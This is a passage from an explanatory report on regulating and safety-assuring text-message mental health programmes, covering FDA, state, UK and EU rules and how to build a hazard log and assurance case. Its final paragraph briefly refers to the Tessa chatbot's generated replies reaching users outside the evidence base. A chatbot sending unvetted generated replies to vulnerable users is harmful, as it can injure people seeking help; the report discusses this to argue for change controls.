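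Covering nights and weekends adds to the cost because keeping one person on duty at all times takes more than four full-time staff. Sona's clinicians worked around the clock but only five days a week, and 8 of the 50 alerts from conversations came at weekends. Teenagers in Bloom and colleagues' study were most likely to write about suicide between midnight and 6 am.

Swaminathan and colleagues' company already had a crisis team, which used the classifier to decide which messages to read first. Patients' messages had previously waited a mean of more than nine hours. With the classifier, the median wait was about ten minutes. Comparing a mean with a median may exaggerate the improvement, because a few very long delays can raise the mean, but the improvement is still large.

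A person who stops responding may also need help. *Effectiveness and Feasibility of Self-Monitoring for Weight Management*, a plan for a trial in people with severe mental illness, treats a sudden stop after heavy use as a reason to check on the person's welfare immediately. But a safety officer will look at the data only once a month, so the check could come weeks late. A large texting service could not phone everyone who stops replying, but it could start with people whose last ratings were very low.

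A service with no clinicians on call can at least send crisis numbers automatically, within seconds of a worrying reply. In StayWell, 19 people would have received such a message unnecessarily, but that is a small problem compared with a day's wait for the one person who needed it. The service should also tell people at sign-up that nobody reads their messages as they arrive. StayWell's investigator reminded someone of this in reply to a message about dying, when the person may have been hoping that someone was listening.

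## What regulators require and how a safety case is assembled

A texting provider's legal obligations depend largely on what it claims the programme is for, so two services that send identical texts can have very different obligations. The law does not require every programme to count adverse events or staff a crisis line.

### When a texting programme is a medical device

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent a disease. In 2016 Congress excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to any disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, explains how it currently distinguishes the two in *General Wellness* (2026), non-binding guidance dated 6 January.

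The FDA counts a claim to help people manage stress as general wellness, but not a claim to help treat an anxiety disorder. A maker may name a chronic condition if it claims only that a healthy habit "may help living well with" the condition or may help reduce the risk of it, and if experts generally accept the link. One of the FDA's examples is software that records sleep, work and exercise, which may help people live well with anxiety.

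The product must also be low risk. Text messages involve no implants or lasers, which the FDA asks about, but the agency also recommends considering whether it already regulates products of the same type. It regulates computerised behavioural therapy, and a daily tip taken from CBT looks like a small piece of such therapy. None of the guidance's examples covers this case, so a cautious company would ask the agency before launch.

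For products that qualify, the FDA does not intend to enforce its rules on registration, review before sale, manufacturing quality or the reporting of harm. A product can qualify without anyone having shown that it is safe or effective.

Some apps fall into a middle category between wellness products and regulated treatments. Guerrieri (2025), in *FDA Perspective*, gives the example of an app that offers a "Skill of the Day" to people diagnosed with anxiety. The app may legally be a device, but the FDA chooses not to enforce the requirements because the risk is low. The FDA applies the same policy to apps for people with depression, post-traumatic stress disorder and obsessive compulsive disorder. In the FDA's example, the user can look up a skill when anxious, so it is less clear whether the policy covers an algorithm that decides which skill to send.

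Software that treats a psychiatric disorder gets full oversight. Under *21 C.F.R. § 882.5801*, a computerised behavioural therapy device is available only on prescription and alongside clinician-supervised outpatient treatment. The maker must describe a validated model of therapy and supply clinical data that validate it "as implemented by the device", so trials of CBT with a therapist are not enough. FindLaw's *Computerized behavioral therapy device for psychiatric disorders* reproduces the labelling rules, which include warnings that the device is not a standalone therapy and does not replace medication.

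Scott (2025), in *FDA Perspective*, lists six products authorised under this regulation. They include Rejoyn for people with major depression who take antidepressants, Daylight for generalised anxiety disorder, and MamaLift Plus for mild to moderate postpartum depression.

### Software that changes after approval

A significant change to an authorised device can require a new submission, which would be unworkable for frequently updated software. The FDA therefore lets makers submit a predetermined change control plan. It reviews the plan with the original application, and the maker can then carry out the authorised changes without applying again (Maynard Nexsen, *The AI in SaMD Trifecta*). *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025) dates the guidance on these plans to December 2024 and the final version to August 2025.

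Guerrieri describes three parts. The description of modifications sets out what the maker intends to change, such as adding up to 50 texts a year to existing categories. The modification protocol covers how the maker will develop, test and release each change. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

An algorithm that selects from a fixed library suits such a plan, because the maker can list every option and limit the probability of selecting each one. A language model is harder to cover in a plan. Guerrieri's slides leave open how specific a plan for generative software can be, what boundaries automatic updates need, and how users will learn of them. A maker that rents its model from another company may not control when the model changes.

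Two further FDA guidance documents would help. One, a draft from January 2025, recommends that makers of AI devices plan how they will monitor performance after launch. The other would cover clinical evidence for digital mental health treatments. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists the final version of the first as a lower priority and the second as still "under construction".

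### The November 2025 meeting and what followed

On 6 November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about a hypothetical prescription therapy that a language model would deliver to adults with major depression who were not seeing a therapist. The committee's advice does not bind the agency. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), members thought such a product could shorten waits and widen access, but worried about missed signs of self-harm, unsafe advice and changes in the model's behaviour over time.

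They wanted trials with stronger comparison groups than waitlists, few exclusions, and outcomes beyond a depression questionnaire, including daily functioning. They also asked for the rate at which the software misses safety events. StayWell would have met the first of these requests but not the last, since nobody knows how many crises its keyword alerts missed.

The committee considered sale without a prescription much riskier. For people already diagnosed with depression, members would consider such sale only for mild cases, and only with evidence as strong as that required for supervised use. They judged that current AI could not reliably diagnose depression on its own, a task that requires ruling out other illnesses and detecting suicidal thoughts. For anyone aged 21 or under, they wanted large paediatric trials and continuous oversight by a clinician.

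Several speakers disagreed about how to oversee software that keeps changing. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team built Therabot, argued that developers should do the testing and the FDA should audit how they do it. Michael Abrams of the advocacy group Public Citizen wanted the agency to examine the risk of drift before approval, arguing that it too often approves first and looks for problems later. These positions are compatible for a texting programme, because a developer can show before launch that its monitoring detects deliberately introduced faults, and the agency can later inspect the monitoring records.

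The FDA has since gathered evidence and opinions but has set no specific rules for generative devices. Its *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* lets selected companies offer unauthorised devices, including ones for depression and anxiety, to patients in a new Medicare payment programme. A clinician must supervise the treatment, and the company must collect data on outcomes and is expected to apply for authorisation eventually. Companies can also ask the agency not to enforce its rules on informed consent and ethics review, which is a considerable concession for unproven products.

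Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot* describes one participant, an AI voice agent that delivers 20-minute CBT sessions by phone, even to a landline, which gives it a reach close to that of texting. Clinicians review the sessions, get safety alerts as they happen and can take over.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI medical devices in general. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions in it. The discussion paper proposes assessing risk on two scales: how independently a device acts and how serious an error would be, as summarised in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). An algorithm that picks an approved tip and a language model that answers a message about suicide both act alone, but the algorithm's errors are usually minor, while an error by the language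 model could be fatal.

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither guidance nor a proposed policy change. The comment period closed on 19 October, and the agency received hundreds of comments, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026).

### State laws and consent to texts

A programme that meets FDA rules may still break state law. In August 2025, Illinois passed a law that bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for administrative work, but not for therapeutic communication with clients. The law exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. A service that texts stress tips could probably rely on that exemption, but one that advertises treatment for depression could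 not. Even a prescription programme might break the law if its algorithm counts as AI communicating with a patient.

Nevada's 2025 law forbids providers from claiming that an AI system can give professional mental health care. Utah's 2025 law covers chatbots that use generative AI and requires them to disclose that they are not human. A service that sends prewritten texts falls outside Utah's law, but could be covered if it replaced those texts with a language model that holds conversations.

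The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 requires prior consent to receive automated texts, and written consent if they are marketing. In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the definition of automated dialling to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator, so a programme that texts a list of subscribers may fall outside that part of the law. Relying on this instead of recording consent would be unwise, because damages start at $500 per text and a record of consent costs almost nothing.

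Federal rules in force since April 2025 let people withdraw consent in any reasonable way and give senders up to ten business days to comply. "Please don't text me any more" should therefore count, even if the software recognises only "STOP". Ten days is far too long for someone upset by the messages, and a programme should stop at once. The Federal Communications Commission also runs a database of disconnected numbers, which senders can use to find subscribers whose number may now belong to a stranger.

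### The United Kingdom and the European Union

In February 2025, Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published guidance on digital mental health technologies. Under it, software is a medical device if it has a medical purpose and does enough to achieve it. A programme that uses a patient's ratings to select her treatment probably qualifies, but a page of advice about depression does too little. Fierce Healthcare reports that Limbic's British product, which offers guided CBT exercises, is a Class IIa device, above the lowest risk class.

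The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on what is worth buying. The 2022 version of its evidence standards framework puts products that promote good health in tier B and products that treat a condition in tier C. Tier C products need studies showing that they are effective and evidence that the benefit continues in ordinary use. The framework is not law, but companies that don't follow it will have difficulty selling their products.

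England also comes closest to requiring an assurance case. The NHS standard DCB0129 requires makers of health software to keep a log of hazards and write a clinical safety case, which a qualified clinician must approve.

European Union device law similarly excludes software for lifestyle and well-being. Software that informs treatment decisions is in Class IIa or higher, so an outside body must assess it. Adaptive messaging could be in a much higher class. The EU's guidance on classifying software gives the example of a cognitive therapy program that adapts treatment for depression to its own diagnostic feedback, and places it in Class III, the strictest. It is debatable whether a daily mood rating is "diagnostic", and a company would want an answer before designing its trial.

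The EU's AI Act adds duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight for AI in devices that need outside assessment. As passed in 2024, the Act applies these duties from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028, so developers need to check the amended text before planning around either date. The Act's requirement to tell people when they are dealing directly with an AI system was due to apply earlier, from August 2026.

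### One programme under two claims

A company could sell a programme that works like StayWell's adaptive version, with 200 clinician-approved texts, either as a way to manage everyday stress or as a treatment for depression.

| | Managing everyday stress | Treating depression |
|---|---|---|
| Status in the US | Probably general wellness | Prescription device, used alongside clinical care |
| Trial before launch | The FDA requires none | Clinical data on this programme, normally from a randomised trial |
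| Reporting harm to the FDA | Not enforced | Required for serious cases |
| Changing the algorithm | No FDA review | Within an agreed plan, or a new submission |
| UK | Probably not a device; NICE tier B | Device; NICE tier C |
| EU | Probably not a device | Class IIa or higher, with AI Act duties to follow |

For the treatment claim, Scott lists a randomised trial with a reasonable control group, suitable outcomes and enough time to show a clinical benefit. If the texts reduce depression by 0.25 standard deviations, about the average in past reviews, the trial needs about 250 people per group for 80 per cent power. Allowing for a fifth of final scores to be missing, the company would need to recruit about 630 people in total. Most companies would do better not to claim that the algorithm itself reduces symptoms, because that would also require a group that receives randomly chosen tips and,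 going by StayWell's result, about 900 people per group.

The FDA requires none of this for the stress version, although the Federal Trade Commission still expects advertisers to have scientific evidence for health claims. But a stress service that recruited through advertisements similar to StayWell's might well attract the same people, and StayWell's participants had average scores just above the usual cut-off for depression. At the advisory committee's public hearing, Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research said that wellness and treatment overlap, and that vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis.

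The wellness rules may discourage a company from checking whether people are getting worse. In a passage mainly about wearable sensors, the FDA lists references to clinical conditions or diagnostic thresholds as features that disqualify a product from being treated as a wellness product. A company might therefore drop the PHQ-8, because it has a cut-off, and lose its best way to check. The same passage allows a notice that seeing a professional may be helpful, provided it does not name a disease or call the result abnormal. A stress programme could ask neutral questions about distress and send that notice to people with high scores.

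### Building the assurance case

The assurance case for the treatment version starts with its intended use. The programme is for adults aged 22 and over with mild to moderate depression, whose clinician prescribes it alongside other care. It excludes people with recent suicidal thoughts or self-harm, because skills training did not help such patients in Simon and colleagues' trial and may have harmed them. It also excludes people with an eating disorder until reviewers have checked the library for texts that could hurt them.

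The next step is to list hazards. Scott uses the method of ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks, which links each hazard to a situation where it could cause harm, the harm itself, and a control. Her table gives example controls for a missed crisis, but only a question mark for inadequate therapeutic content. The list for this programme might begin as follows.

| Hazard | Situation | Possible harm | Control |
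|---|---|---|---|
| Missed crisis | Nobody reads a reply about suicide | Self-harm or death | Crisis numbers within seconds; a clinician on call |
| Unsuitable tip | An exercise tip reaches someone who exercises compulsively | Relapse | A second review of each text; exclusions by condition |
| Biased learning | A tip upsets people, who then stop sending ratings | Worsening depression | A cautious default for people who fall silent |
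| Wrong recipient | A stranger now has the patient's number | Loss of privacy | Regular number checks; neutral wording |

The controls include limits on the algorithm, which may choose only among approved categories and three times of day, and may send no more than one tip a day. It cannot edit a text or change its own reward. The probability of choosing each option must stay between 5 and 50 per cent, except after a mood rating of 1 or 2, when the software chooses from a short list approved for bad days. If someone does not answer for five days, the tips stop and the programme asks whether they want to continue.

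Each claim then gets evidence from before launch and a result afterwards that would count against it.

| Claim | Evidence before launch | Trigger after launch | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| It sends what it should | Tests with deliberate faults; replayed decisions | Any mismatch in a replay, or any text after an opt-out | Engineer suspends the learning, or all texts if opt-outs fail |
| People use it | A pilot with unpaid patients in ordinary clinics | Fewer than half still reply in week four | Team contacts a sample of those who stopped |
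| It helps | The randomised trial | Average improvement falls below the range seen in the trial | Clinical lead pauses enrolment |
| It does not cause unacceptable harm | Deterioration in each trial group; crisis-detection tests that count missed cases | 44 or more of 500 patients deteriorate | Safety officer pauses the tips and reviews the cases |

The team can repeat the calculation behind the figure of 44 with its own data. Suppose 6.7 per cent of patients deteriorated in the trial, the average rate in trials of apps. About 33 or 34 of 500 patients would then be expected to get worse, with a standard deviation of 5.6. Chance alone would produce 44 or more about 4 per cent of the time, so a team that checked every quarter would get a false alarm roughly once every six years. If the true rate rose to 10 per cent, the check would detect it about 83 per cent of the time.

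The check counts only people who answer the questionnaire, so the team must separately follow up patients who stop responding after giving low ratings. It also has no control group, so a hard winter could trigger it even if the programme did no harm. The company could permanently keep a small group on randomly chosen tips. Comparing the groups would show whether the algorithm's choices were causing harm, but not whether the texts themselves were, because both groups would receive them.

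Stopping the programme should be easier than restarting it. The engineer on duty, the clinician on call and the safety officer can each stop it at any hour without asking a manager. Restarting it requires both the safety officer and the clinical lead, and neither one's pay should depend on enrolment.

### Which changes reopen which claims

| Change | Sends what it should | People use it | It helps | No unacceptable harm |
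|---|---|---|---|---|
| One new text in an existing category | Check its category and language | No | No | Review that text |
| A new reward | Reopen | Reopen | Reopen | Reopen |
| A new language model that writes to patients | Reopen | Reopen | Reopen | Reopen |
| A new language model that only detects crises | Retest the alerts | No | No | Reopen |

A single new text changes very little, but a company that replaced ten texts a month would have a largely different library within a year, while still relying on a trial of the old one. The safety case therefore needs a limit on total changes, such as a fifth of the library, beyond which the claim of benefit must also be reassessed.

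Changing an algorithm's reward from mood to replies may change the mix of tips it sends and how they affect people, even though the edit leaves every text the same and may take only one line of code. The team should first run the new version on simulated patients, then compare it with the old version in a randomised test that measures symptoms. A company could include small additions to the text library in its change-control plan, but should expect to need a new submission if it changes the reward.

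If a language model drafts texts that clinicians review before adding them to the library, each draft counts as an ordinary new text. If the model writes directly to patients, the trial of prewritten texts no longer supports any claim about the messages they receive. Earlier evidence also stops applying when a supplier replaces the model without changing its name, so the contract should require the supplier to give notice and let the company keep using the old version while it tests the new one.

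### The objection that it becomes paperwork

A safety case can be long and well organised and still fail to protect anyone. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although the Nimrod fleet had a completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe and had treated the work as a box-ticking exercise. A small charity with a texting service is even more at risk of this, since it may buy a template, fill it in once to satisfy a health service and never open it again. Working on the document also takes time away from reading patients' replies.

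This objection is partly right, and a low-risk wellness service should have a safety case of only a few pages. But a safety case is useful when it can lead the team to interrupt the programme. Its claims should therefore be testable, such as "fewer than 44 of 500 patients deteriorate", rather than "the team monitors safety", which no result could disprove. An outside clinician should try to refute the claims, and the team should occasionally plant a problem, such as a test message about suicide at 3 a.m., and time the response.

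A contract that required the charity to approve any change to how Tessa produced its answers might also have kept the chatbot's generated replies from reaching users. Someone would then have had to ask whether the evidence from the prewritten version still applied.
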